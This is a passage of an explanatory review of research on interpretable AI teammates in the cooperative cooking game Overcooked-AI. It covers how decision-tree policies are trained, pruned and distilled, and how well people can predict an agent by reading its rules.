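# How people understand and predict an AI teammate whose policy they can read: evidence from cooperative games

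## Cooperative games, policies and what a human partner needs to know

Human-machine teaming is the study of people and artificial agents working together on a task. Many of its experiments use Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked*. A person controls one chef, a program controls the other, and they make onion soup for a shared score.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the game and described a situation that recurs in it. One pot holds a finished soup and another still needs onions. The person stands near the dishes and the finished soup, and the agent faces the unfilled pot. The dish is closer to the person, but in this kitchen the person is better placed to fill pots and the agent is better placed to deliver soup, so the best plan is for the person to fetch an onion while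 the agent fetches a dish. If the agent is about to fetch an onion instead, the person should take the dish. When both go for a dish, the pot stays unfilled and one of the two trips is wasted, which Carroll and colleagues call a coordination failure.

In the field's terms, the *state* of the kitchen is where the chefs stand, what they hold, and what is in each pot and on each counter at one instant. An *action* is what a chef does next. A *policy* is the rule a player uses to choose an action in each state, and the *reward* is the points that follow, which in this game go to both players equally. To choose between onion and dish, the person needs to know what the agent's policy prescribes in the current state.

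Researchers write the whole situation as a two-player cooperative Markov game. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, define it by six items, ⟨S, A, T, R, ρ₀, H⟩. S is the set of possible states and A the set of actions open to each player. T, the transition function, takes a state and the two players' actions and gives the probability of each possible next state. R takes the same inputs and gives the shared reward. ρ₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states, and H, the horizon, is the length of a round. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the two actions, whatever happened earlier. If the agent follows policy π and the person follows policy σ, the team can expect a total of

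J(π, σ) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, b₀) + R(s₁, a₁, b₁) + … + R(s_H, a_H, b_H) ]

where s is the state at each step, a the agent's action, b the person's, and E the average over everything that chance decides.

J depends on both policies, so an agent has no score of its own. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with an agent that Carroll's group had released. When the person tried to pass ingredients across a central counter, the agent stood still for about 80% of the remaining round and the team scored 0. When the person gave that up and carried ingredients around the kitchen as the agent did, the same pair scored 40.

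Knowing π simplifies the person's problem a good deal. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The chance that the person's action b leads from state s to state s′ is then

P(s′ | s, b) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

which adds up the agent's possible actions, each weighted by its probability. The agent has become part of the kitchen, like a pot with a known cooking time, and what remains is a planning problem for one. Carroll and colleagues made the same move in the opposite direction: to train an agent for human partners, they built a learned model of human play into the environment and let the agent practise against it. Nobody at a keyboard computes this sum, of course. But it does show which knowledge is worth having, namely what the agent will do in the states that are about to come up.

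### The rules, and why researchers use games like this

In Carroll and colleagues' version, players place three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns 20 points. A chef has six actions: up, down, left, right, do nothing, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the chef is facing. Dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. If both chefs try to enter the same square, neither moves. A round, or teaming episode, lasted 400 timesteps in their experiments.

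The five original kitchens pose different problems. Cramped Room is so small that the chefs keep colliding. Asymmetric Advantages gives each player a side of the kitchen that suits some jobs better than others, as in the onion-or-dish example. In Coordination Ring, the chefs share a narrow loop and have to agree on which way to go round. Forced Coordination puts a barrier between them, so neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, players do better by passing onions over the counter than by walking them round, though they may not see this at first.

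Later studies changed the rules, so raw scores from different papers cannot be compared. Paleja and colleagues (2024) awarded 60 points for a soup in Forced Coordination and cut the round to 200 timesteps. They also made the two players move simultaneously, because otherwise a program's speed could dominate the score. Their agent received the state of the kitchen as 13 yes-or-no facts about held objects, pots and counters, and chose among macro-actions such as "get an onion", each of which stands for many small moves. They added a kitchen called Optional Collaboration, where a soup of mixed onions and tomatoes earns 50 points and a single-ingredient soup earns 30. In that kitchen, two scripted chefs who shared ingredients scored 408, while two who worked separately scored 306.

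Competitive games are poorly suited to studying what people need to know about an AI teammate, because an opponent's mistake helps the agent, while a partner's mistake, or a mistaken belief about the partner, hurts the whole team. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with two small decision trees. In the competitive one, the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but its human opponent makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative one, the agent chooses the branch that could earn 8 because it expects its human partner to play for 8 too, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst outcome available.

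Agents that practise only with copies of themselves, a method called self-play, are especially prone to habits that human partners don't share. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own, such agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a code no human partner would guess. In Overcooked-AI, Carroll and colleagues paired 60 people with one of three kinds of agent. The agent trained with a model of human play did better with people than the self-play and similar agents in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two.

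Cooperative games also let experimenters study teamwork in a simple, controlled form. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) says that a joint activity requires a shared goal and interdependent actions, and treats Hanabi as a prototype because players accept both when they enter the game. Overcooked-AI meets the same requirements. Its rounds are short and the kitchen can be reset each time, so a researcher can pair the same person with the same agent repeatedly and see whether anything improves.

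Zhang, Liang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that have used *Overcooked* to study zero-shot coordination, which means working with a partner one has never met. Nearly all of them try to build an agent that copes with any partner, but this work also offers some evidence that predicting a partner helps. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026, a different group) used a large language model to write an agent's policy as a tree of explicit rules, with one part predicting the human's behaviour and the other choosing the agent's action. With human partners, the full agent had the highest average reward in all five kitchens, and a version without the prediction part had the lowest. When a soup was ready and the agent predicted that the person would deliver it, the agent could prepare onions for the next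 pot instead of going to deliver the same soup. The study tested a program that predicts a human, so it doesn't show whether a human would gain as much from predicting the program, and people have less time and attention for making predictions.

### Reading, explanation and watching

The most direct way to learn what an agent will do is to read its policy. This requires an *interpretable* (or white-box) policy, which is one that a person can follow directly. The usual form is a decision tree, a branching set of questions about the state that ends in an action. In an invented tree for the onion-or-dish moment, the first question is whether the agent is holding a dish. If it is, it collects the soup. If not, the second question is whether a soup is ready. If one is, the agent gets a dish; otherwise it gets an onion. A player who has read this tree and sees a finished soup and an empty-handed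 agent can predict that the agent will go for a dish, and so goes for the onion. Researchers call this way of predicting an agent's action simulating the policy.

A real tree may not specify a single action. In the 2024 agents of Paleja and colleagues, each branch ends in a set of action probabilities, so even a perfect reader may learn only that the agent will probably fetch a dish. But the tree on the screen is the actual policy learned through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), not a simplified version of it. If a prediction is wrong, either the reader made a mistake or the agent happened to take a different action.

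A *black-box* policy is one that the user cannot inspect. It is usually a neural network, whose many numerical parameters have no meaning that a player could use. The term also covers a readable policy that the user never sees. In one experimental condition, Paleja and colleagues gave participants a tree-based teammate but withheld the tree. Whether a policy is a black box depends on the user's access, so an experimenter can keep the agent the same and vary only what the person knows about it.

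A designer can supply an external explanation for a black-box policy. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (Wang, Chen and Liu, 2024) extended the *Overcooked* display with a trail of arrows and icons showing where the agent will probably go next. Three arrows, right, right and up, might suggest that the agent is taking its ingredient to the top-left pot. Players can read this display quickly and without logical reasoning. However, a second model makes the forecast, so it can be wrong even when the agent follows its policy exactly, and it covers only the next few moves without giving the rule behind them.

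Players can also learn an agent's habits by watching it. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, note that players must keep track of their partner's behaviour throughout the task. Carroll and colleagues observed informally that some agents in Cramped Room always carried soup out by the same path, even with a person standing in it, and that players learned to keep clear. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, call constant monitoring "costly and tedious". Players also see only the states that happen to arise. Because everyone who plays also watches, an experiment on readable policies has to show that reading adds something to what a player would have noticed anyway.

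### Four claims

The case for readable teammates rests on a chain of claims:

1. People can run a readable policy correctly.
2. Doing so makes them more aware of what the agent is doing and will do.
3. That awareness improves the team's result.
4. Repeated play strengthens all of this.

Paleja's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), states that a transparent policy such as a decision tree can give users a lasting understanding of how an agent decides, that this understanding supports awareness, and that awareness helps the person predict the agent and plan around it. The thesis adds that teamwork develops over time.

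Being able to read an agent's policy may not improve the team's score, for several reasons. Someone who traces a decision tree correctly at a desk may not have time to do it while a soup is cooking, and studying the tree takes attention away from the kitchen. A player may know exactly what the agent will do and still gain little, because the agent plays so badly that no response can make up for it. If scores do rise over several rounds, the cause may be practice, so the comparison has to include people who play just as often without seeing the policy.

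Researchers disagree about how far to assume that a readable policy helps a human partner. Paleja and colleagues (2024) hold that successful real-world teaming is not feasible without white-box methods, especially in safety-critical fields such as healthcare and manufacturing. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers that called formal specifications (precise logical statements of what a system may do) interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on people other than its own authors. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up experiment co-authored by both Paleja and Siu, judged the usefulness of such specifications to human readers "still unsupported".

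In this literature, "robot" often means a character on a screen. The "cobot" (collaborative robot) in the 2021 study by Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues is a figure in the building game Minecraft, and the researchers designed its decision trees by hand as stand-ins for learned ones. Paleja's thesis has "human-robot collaboration" in its title, but its experiments on teaming with people use Minecraft and Overcooked-AI. The 2024 paper leaves collaborative robots in real workplaces to future work. A physical robot would add sensor errors, gripper slips and some danger to the person beside it, which a player in a virtual kitchen doesn't have to consider when predicting what the other chef will do.

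## How a learned policy is made readable

A readable policy for an agent in Overcooked-AI can be very small. This invented tree covers an agent with empty hands:

- Is a soup ready?
  - Yes: fetch a dish.
  - No: is the partner holding an onion?
    - Yes: fetch a dish with probability 0.7, or an onion with probability 0.3.
    - No: fetch an onion.

The tree has two decision nodes (the questions) and three leaves (the outcomes). It defines a policy in which π(dish | s) is 1 in every state s where a soup is ready, 0.7 where no soup is ready and the partner (the human player) holds an onion, and 0 in all other states.

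Anyone who knows the game could write such a tree in a minute, but getting a computer to learn one that plays well is much harder. Researchers have tried training a tree directly by reinforcement learning, fitting a tree to a trained neural network's behaviour, and having a language model write the tree as code.

### Training a tree directly

Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy by following a gradient. The training program calculates how a slight change to each number in the policy would affect the expected reward, then adjusts the numbers to increase it. This fails with an ordinary decision tree. If a node tests whether a cooking timer is above 5, moving the threshold to 5.01 leaves the agent's action the same in almost every state, so the gradient is zero, and in the few states where the action does change, it switches abruptly.

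A *differentiable decision tree* avoids the problem by making each node soft. In place of a yes or no, the node outputs

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(w·x − b)))

Here x is the list of features that describe the state, w holds one weight for each feature, w·x is the weighted sum, b is the threshold and a is the steepness. The output y is the probability of taking the "yes" branch. If the weighted sum exceeds the threshold by 0.4, the node outputs about 0.60 with a = 1 and about 0.98 with a = 10. As a grows without limit, the node approaches an ordinary yes/no test. At moderate values of a, a small change in w or b produces a small change in y, so the training program can use the slope to adjust w and b.

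A soft tree takes both branches at once and blends the results. With one node and two leaves,

π(action | s) = y · p_yes(action) + (1 − y) · p_no(action)

where p_yes and p_no are the action probabilities at the two leaves. Suppose the soup-ready node in the small tree above were soft and gave 0.60, while the onion node gave a firm no. The agent would then fetch a dish with probability 0.60, a number that appears at none of the leaves.

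Earlier researchers had fitted soft trees to fixed datasets. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) trained them while the agent was playing. To find which kind of reinforcement learning suits soft trees, they compared Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action, with policy-gradient learning, which adjusts the action probabilities directly. Their test was a toy world of four states in a row, where the correct threshold is 2.5. Under Q-learning, the update fell to zero at five thresholds, only one of which was correct. Under policy-gradient learning, it fell to zero only at about 2.465. Silva and colleagues therefore recommended policy gradients, and later work on Overcooked-AI trees also uses a policy-gradient method.

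A trained soft tree is still unreadable, because every node mixes all the features and every leaf contributes to every decision. Silva and colleagues made their trees readable after training by keeping only the feature with the largest weight at each node, turning each node's test into a strict yes or no, and keeping only the most likely action at each leaf. The average reward barely changed in a pole-balancing task, from 500 to 499.5, but it fell from 97.9 to −88 in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. The conversion discards the contribution of the smaller weights, which is large in some tasks.

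Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, moved the conversion inside the training. Their procedure, *differentiable crispification*, has two steps, which the program applies to the nodes every time the agent chooses an action. They illustrate it with a node that has two features, x = (2, 3), weights w = (2, 1), threshold b = 1 and steepness a = 1:

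1. The program keeps the largest weight and sets the other to zero. The node now computes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, which the soft formula turns into a probability of 0.95.
2. The program rounds 0.95 up to 1, so the decision takes the "yes" branch and no other.

The node now tests only one feature, checking whether x₁ is greater than 0.5. If x₁ is a yes-or-no fact such as "a soup is ready", coded as 1 or 0, the node checks whether that fact is true.

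Picking the largest weight and rounding the result both have zero slope, so on their own they would stop the learning. The *straight-through trick* gets round this. When the agent acts, the program uses the hard value. When the program computes the gradient, it uses the slope of the smooth function that the hard value replaced. A common way to write this is

output = soft + constant(hard − soft)

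where "constant" marks a quantity that the gradient calculation treats as fixed. The output equals the hard value, but its slope is that of the soft one. In the example, the node outputs exactly 1, while the gradient calculation uses the slope of the soft curve at 0.95, which is about 0.045. The weights that the program has set to zero also still receive updates, so a node can switch from one feature to another in the course of training.

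Each update is an approximation because the borrowed slope is not the crisp tree's true slope. But the tree that earns the reward during training is the same crisp tree that people will read. On a pendulum-balancing task, Paleja and colleagues (2022) found that a soft tree scored 1,000 before it was converted to a crisp one and 5 afterward, while a tree that was crisp throughout training scored 984.

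A tree can also be trained directly without soft nodes. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method that uses ordinary tree-fitting techniques to improve a policy step by step along the gradient. In 4 of its 17 test environments, one of the decision-tree methods outperformed the neural networks.

### Probabilities at the leaves

For their 2024 experiment in Overcooked-AI, Paleja and colleagues used crisp nodes, which are strict yes/no tests, in what they call an *Interpretable Discrete Control Tree*. "Discrete" means that the agent chooses from a list of macro-actions, whereas a driving agent would set a continuous quantity such as a steering angle. The agent draws its next macro-action from the probabilities at the leaf it reaches. The researchers accept that a tree with a single action per leaf may be easier to understand, but they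 found that such trees could not reach similar performance in training.

The 0.7/0.3 leaf in the small tree suggests why a leaf might mix two actions. When the person is holding an onion, it may be the third one for the pot, in which case someone will soon need a dish, or it may be the first, in which case the pot needs more onions. The tree doesn't distinguish these cases, so a leaf with one fixed action would always be wrong in one of them. Mixing the two actions is a compromise, and randomness also lets the agent try alternatives while it is learning. But even a reader's best prediction at this leaf, "dish", will be wrong three times in ten.

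To make the leaves easier to remember, Paleja and colleagues add an *L1 penalty* to the training objective. It is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers at the leaves, multiplied by a small constant. Penalties of this kind tend to push small entries to zero. The aim is a sparse leaf with one or two likely actions, rather than one that also gives a 2% chance to each of five others. The published formula doesn't specify whether the penalty applies to the probabilities at a leaf or to the raw scores from which the program computes them. It can only have an effect if it applies to the raw scores, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and the sum of their absolute values can't change.

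### Contextual pruning

A tree for human readers has to be small, but small trees train badly. A three-leaf tree has only two nodes, and if both start on unhelpful features, the tree has no other nodes to learn from. A large tree contains many small subtrees with different starting values, so at least one is more likely to start well placed. Paleja and colleagues compare this to the "lottery ticket hypothesis" about neural networks, which holds that a large network trains well because it happens to contain a good small one. When they trained trees of 8 to 256 leaves in the Forced Coordination kitchen, the larger trees reached higher scores.

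A full tree with 256 leaves has 255 decision nodes, far too many for a player to study between rounds. *Contextual pruning* shrinks it by removing every branch that no state can reach. Suppose training has produced this tree:

- Is a soup ready?
  - Yes: fetch a dish.
  - No: is the partner holding an onion?
    - Yes: is a soup ready?
      - Yes: fetch an onion.
      - No: fetch a dish (0.7) or an onion (0.3).
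    - No: is the value of "a pot is empty" above 1.4?
      - Yes: put the held item on the counter.
      - No: fetch an onion.

The pruning program starts at the top of the tree with a range of possible values for each feature, which here is 0 to 1 because every feature in this kitchen is a yes-or-no fact. It then works down level by level, and each question narrows the range for the nodes below it. The answer to the second "is a soup ready?" can only be no, because the top node has already ruled out yes, so the program deletes the question and its "yes" branch. It also removes the test for a value above 1.4, since the feature never exceeds 1. (Training can produce such a threshold because nothing forces b to stay within the feature's range.) The result is the three-leaf tree from the start of the section.

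After this kind of pruning, the small tree gives the same action probabilities as the large one in every state that can occur. The method can miss dead branches, though, because it tracks the range of each feature separately. For example, a chef can't hold an onion and a dish at the same time, but separate ranges don't express that, so a branch that requires both would stay in the tree.

Paleja and colleagues report that pruning made their trees 64 to 128 times smaller. It reduced the 256-leaf trees they trained for the human experiment to two and three leaves. Pruning did not change the trees' behaviour, so nearly all of the 255 decision nodes in each tree must have been redundant or impossible to reach. The learned policies were simple, and the extra nodes were useful only for finding them during training.

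### Features and macro-actions, and what they hide

The 2024 trees also stay small because their nodes test yes-or-no features and their leaves are macro-actions, such as "get an onion". A standard route-finding algorithm called A* then works out the steps and recalculates the route at every timestep. If the nodes tested coordinates and the leaves were single steps, just walking to the onion dispenser would take many tests of where the agent stands, what is in the way and which direction it faces.

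Part of the agent's behaviour lies outside the tree. In the narrow loop of Coordination Ring, for example, a leaf that reads "get an onion" doesn't show which way round the agent will go or how long the trip will take, so a player who understands the tree perfectly can still collide with the agent.

The features also leave out information. None of them records where anyone is standing, so the agent can't choose the closer job, even though a person might expect it to. In the small tree above, a soup that needs one more timestep counts as "not ready", just like an empty pot. A human partner who can see the timer may go for the onion, expecting the agent to fetch a dish, when the tree's output is "fetch an onion".

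The right level of detail for a readable policy is an open question. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), which extends the crispification work, states that the relationship between tree depth and interpretability "is not clear", and that end users may not understand a raw output, such as a steering angle, unless it is processed further.

### Distillation: fitting a tree to a neural network

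In *distillation*, researchers first train a neural network (the teacher) by reinforcement learning, and then fit a tree (the student) that imitates it. They do this because networks are easier to train than trees, and there are fast, well-tested algorithms for fitting a tree to labelled examples.

The simplest version is *behaviour cloning*. The teacher plays many rounds, a program records each state with the action the teacher took, and a tree-fitting algorithm looks for questions that separate the states by action. The examples come only from states the teacher reached, so once the student makes a mistake, it may enter a state they don't cover, where it is likely to make another. Paleja and colleagues (2022) found that a cloned tree with 256 leaves scored −359 in a simulated lane-keeping task.

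*DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, collects examples from the student's own play:

1. The teacher plays, and the program fits a first tree to the record.
2. The tree plays, and it reaches some states that the teacher never visited.
3. For each of these states, the program looks up what the teacher would have done.
4. The program adds the new examples to the old ones, fits a new tree and returns to step 2.

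In the same lane-keeping task, a DAgger tree with only 16 leaves scored 395.

DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, show how badly this can go wrong. In a small artificial problem, one policy matches the teacher in all but one of the states on its path and earns nothing, because the one mistake forfeits the whole reward. Another policy disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward. Counting disagreements would favour the first. Their alternative, *Q-DAgger*, gives each state a weight:

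weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), taking the minimum over all actions a

V(s) is the total future reward from state s if the agent follows the teacher's policy throughout, and Q(s, a) is the total if it takes action a first and follows the teacher's policy afterwards. The weight is the reward the agent would lose by taking the worst action in that state. If an agent holds a finished soup just before the end of a round, and delivering it earns 20 points while anything else earns 0, the weight is 20. If the agent is choosing between two onion dispensers at nearly the same distance, and the worse choice loses 1 point in the long run, the weight is 1. A tree limited to a few questions should use them to get the soup decision right.

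Bastani and colleagues turned this into a tree-fitting procedure called VIPER, which samples training examples in proportion to their weights and keeps the best tree from all the rounds. On the Atari game Pong, using a handful of features instead of the screen image, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that scored a perfect 21, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes. A tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes. A person could follow one path through any of these trees, but nobody could keep the whole policy in mind during a game. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees fall short of the best available balance between size and performance.

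Bastani and colleagues wanted software to verify their trees, so the trees did not have to be small enough for people to read. In a simplified Pong, their checking program proved that a 31-node tree could lose, although it had played perfectly in tests. When the ball was near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and might miss it. The researchers found the part of the tree responsible and added one node at the top with a safer action; a neural network has no comparable place to insert a rule. When they ran the check again, it found no further failures.

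Most of this work concerns a single agent. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to settings with several learning agents, which are closer to teamwork. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) treated behaviour cloning, DAgger and Q-DAgger as settings of one algorithm, which they used to produce about 40,000 small policies. Behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger on both classic control tasks and simulated robots. More readable policies did not always earn less reward. Kohler and colleagues also note that Q-DAgger needs the teacher's Q-values, which many networks trained by policy gradients don't compute. Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the teacher's action probability.

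Paleja and colleagues (2022) object that a distilled tree only approximates the network it came from. How much this matters depends on which of the two plays the game. If the tree replaces the network, imperfect copying reduces the reward somewhat but doesn't mislead anyone. If the network keeps playing, the tree is only an external explanation, and a reader who traces it correctly can still predict the wrong action.

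### A tree written by a language model

The most recent approach does not use gradients. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues published Co-π-tree (collaboration policy tree), the rule-based agent introduced earlier that predicts its human partner. It uses a language model, GPT-4o, only while the tree is being built, and runs ordinary Python code during a game.

The policy consists of two trees. Both take as input a short description of the kitchen: what each chef is holding, how many onions each pot contains, whether any soup is ready, and what each chef did last. The *partner-prediction tree* predicts what the partner is doing now. For example, if the partner has just picked up an onion and is still holding it, the prediction is "put the onion in the pot". The *action tree* also takes this prediction as input and selects one of six actions: pick up an onion, put it in a pot, pick up a dish,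 fill it with soup, deliver the soup, or put something on a counter.

The trees improve through a loop, which ran ten times in the experiments:

1. The language model receives the rules of the game, the legal actions and a few example scenes, and writes the prediction tree and then the action tree.
2. The model translates both trees into a Python function.
3. A separate program, the executor, runs the function in the game with an AI partner. It turns each chosen action into moves and logs the score, the actions that failed and the predictions that were wrong.
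4. If the score matches or beats the best so far, the new policy replaces the old one. Otherwise the old one stays.
5. The model reads the log, picks out the single most harmful branch and proposes a change to it. This note goes into the next round, together with summaries of earlier successful trees.

When several attempts in a row bring no improvement, the program makes the model's output more random so that the model tries less obvious changes. Limiting each proposal to one branch makes it easier to tell which change helped.

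Zhang and colleagues print one policy before and after refinement. In Cramped Room, with a partner trained to imitate human play, the first version averaged 160.0 points and the refined one 186.7. Three changes produced the gain. The agent now fetches a dish only when no pot still needs onions. If it has picked up a dish too early, it puts the dish down while a soup is cooking. And when a soup is ready and the pots are full, it predicts that an empty-handed partner will pick up a dish, where the first version predicted an onion.

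The printed policy also shows that readable rules can be misleading. Under one revised rule, an agent holding a dish picks up an onion if all the pots are idle. This is impossible because a chef can carry only one item, and the researchers warn the model against this mistake in their instructions. The agent's actual behavior then depends on the executor, or on fallback rules that the model may add when it writes the code, and neither appears in the tree. The action tree also contains many rules for an agent with empty hands. If the program checks them from top to bottom, the first appears to cover every such case, so the others would have no effect. Contextual pruning would remove rules like these, but Co-π-tree does not include this step.

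Zhang and colleagues tested the agent with unfamiliar partners by building each policy with one AI partner and scoring it with others. The partners came from six existing methods, five based on reinforcement learning and one on imitating people. The table compares the agent's average reward per 400-timestep round with that of the best competing agent in each position.

| Kitchen | Co-π-tree as player 0 / player 1 | Best competitor as player 0 / player 1 |
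|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 182.3 / 180.1 | 175.8 / 170.3 |
| Coordination Ring | 165.9 / 162.1 | 155.7 / 152.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 117.8 / 116.0 | 108.8 / 106.0 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 274.6 / 239.1 | 256.7 / 228.6 |
| Forced Coordination | 62.7 / 35.6 | 64.3 / 61.3 |

Co-π-tree came first in eight of the ten settings. The paper's headline improvement of 35.4% is measured against the average of all eight competitors, some of them weak. In the eight settings it won, Co-π-tree beat the best competitor by between 4% and 9%. It did poorly in Forced Coordination. Zhang and colleagues explain that a tree built with one partner can pick up that partner's habits, such as when to leave an onion on the counter, and then fail with a partner who does it differently. Co-π-tree also cut the delay before each decision by 97.1% compared with two agents that consult a language model during play.

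Removing the refinement loop lowered scores by 12 to 19 points in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, where it made little difference. The prediction tree's effect was less clear. In one variant, the language model still wrote a prediction tree, but the action tree did not use the predictions during play. With AI partners, this variant beat the full version in six of the ten settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that acting on a prediction is less reliable when the partner's behaviour is hard to predict.

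The full Co-π-tree scored highest in the trial with human partners. The participants were 20 volunteers from a local university, 9 women and 11 men aged 18 to 30, nearly all new to *Overcooked*. Each played at least five practice rounds, then two rounds with each version of the agent, one in each player position. The order of the agents was random. The published comparison covers the full version, the variant that ignores its predictions during play, and a version with no prediction tree.

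The trial of Co-π-tree measured only reward. In the procedure Zhang and colleagues describe, the volunteers did not see the tree, predict the agent's next action or answer questions about how it worked. The claim that people find the tree easy to understand therefore rests on its format and on the researchers' own reading of one example.

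## Simulating a policy by hand, and how often people get it right

*Simulatability* is how well people can simulate a policy, that is, predict an agent's action by reading its rules. Researchers often take the definition from Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), in which Kohler and colleagues distinguish two senses of the word. In the narrow sense, a policy is simulatable if a person can easily reproduce the calculation that leads from one state to one action, such as tracing a path through a tree. In the broad sense, it is simulatable if a person can easily read and understand the whole policy.

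A policy can be easy to trace by hand but long to read, or the reverse. Suppose a tree asks ten yes-or-no questions on every path. It has 1,023 decision nodes, but finding the action for a single state means answering only ten of them. Now take a tiny neural network with two inputs, two intermediate units and two outputs, one for each possible action. Its 12 numbers fit on one line, but finding one action by hand takes eight multiplications and eight additions, changing any negative intermediate result to zero, and comparing the two outputs. The tree is easier to trace but takes far longer to read. Lipton argued on these grounds that a compact network can be more interpretable than a very deep tree.

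Someone who has read all 12 numbers may still have little idea when the network prefers one action to the other, because the effect of each number depends on the rest. A policy's length is therefore only a rough guide to whether a person can understand it.

Players of a cooperative game can use both abilities. While a soup is cooking, they need to know what the agent will do in the current state. When they plan a round, they may want to know whether the agent ever leaves an onion on the counter for them, which means checking every leaf of the tree. The two tasks are almost the same for the two- and three-leaf trees that Paleja and colleagues used with human partners in 2024, because a person who has traced a couple of states has read most of the tree.

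### How much a perfect reader can predict

In the small tree from the previous section, the agent fetches a dish if a soup is ready. If no soup is ready and the partner holds an onion, the agent fetches a dish with probability 0.7 or an onion with probability 0.3. Otherwise, it fetches an onion.

Suppose the agent makes 20% of its choices with a soup ready, 50% with no soup ready and the partner holding an onion, and 30% in the remaining states. A perfect reader names the likelier action at each leaf and is right in

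0.20 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.85

or 85% of cases. For any tree, the best possible accuracy is

ceiling = Σ_ℓ P(ℓ) · max p_ℓ(a), taking the maximum over all actions a

where P(ℓ) is the share of choices the agent makes at leaf ℓ and p_ℓ(a) is the probability of action a at that leaf. No amount of study gets a reader past this number, because the rest is chance.

The table compares the perfect reader with people who predict in other ways. Each entry is the percentage of all choices that the person predicts correctly.

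| How the person predicts | Soup ready (20%) | Partner holds an onion (50%) | Remaining states (30%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the likelier action at each leaf | 20 | 35 | 30 | 85 |
| Knows the 0.7/0.3 split and varies the guesses to match it | 20 | 29 | 30 | 79 |
| Expects an onion whenever no soup is ready | 20 | 15 | 30 | 65 |
| Always says "dish" | 20 | 35 | 0 | 55 |
| Always says "onion" | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 |

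A person who has never seen the tree can score 55% by answering "dish" every time, so a score of 65% is only a third of the way from that baseline to the 85% ceiling. The person who scores 79% knows the tree perfectly but loses six points by trying to guess the outcome of the agent's random choice.

Random leaves also make experiments harder to interpret, because a wrong prediction can come from either a misreading or an unlucky draw. Researchers can avoid this by marking an answer correct when it names the most likely action at the leaf, or by asking for a probability. A player who correctly answers "a dish, about 70% of the time" has fully understood the leaf, and can pick a job that will be useful whichever item the agent brings.

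In a team game, the ceiling depends on the partner's behavior as well as the tree. What the partner is holding is one of the tree's inputs, so a player who carries onions less often sends the agent to the 0.7/0.3 leaf less often. If the shares became 20%, 20% and 60%, the ceiling would rise to 94%. The agent would be more predictable, but the team might well make less soup.

### Ways to test a reader

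In the simplest test, people see a state and predict the agent's *next action*. For example, if no soup is ready and you are holding nothing, an agent following the small tree will fetch an onion.

Many people could predict the agent's next action from its past behaviour, without simulating its policy. After a few rounds, a player who has never seen the tree may have noticed that the agent tends to fetch a dish when the player is carrying an onion, and an onion otherwise. Predictions based on this pattern will often be right, but they fail when a soup is ready and the player's hands are empty. The player would then expect the agent to fetch an onion, but under the tree it fetches a dish. To find out whether people are simulating the policy, an experimenter has to include states in which the tree leads to a different action from the one players are likely to expect from past behaviour.

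In another format, people predict the agent's action after an input changes. For example, a soup is ready and you are holding an onion, and the question is what the agent would do if you put the onion down. It would still fetch a dish, because the tree checks for a ready soup first and, if there is one, never checks for the onion. Someone who remembers both checks but not their order is likely to get this wrong.

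In the third format, the reader has to find the *input needed for a wanted action*. For example, only a finished soup would make the agent certain to fetch a dish, but when no soup is ready, the player can raise the probability from 0 to 0.7 by picking up an onion. This is the most useful kind of answer for a teammate because it shows how the player can steer the agent. To find it, the reader must search the tree backwards from its leaves.

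These tests measure people's accuracy, not whether they feel they understand the policy. Several of the experiments below measured both, and the two often didn't match.

### Measuring readability without people

Tests with human participants are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues used measurements a computer could make instead. They timed how long a program takes to compute one action, as a proxy for the effort of working that action out, and measured the program's size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

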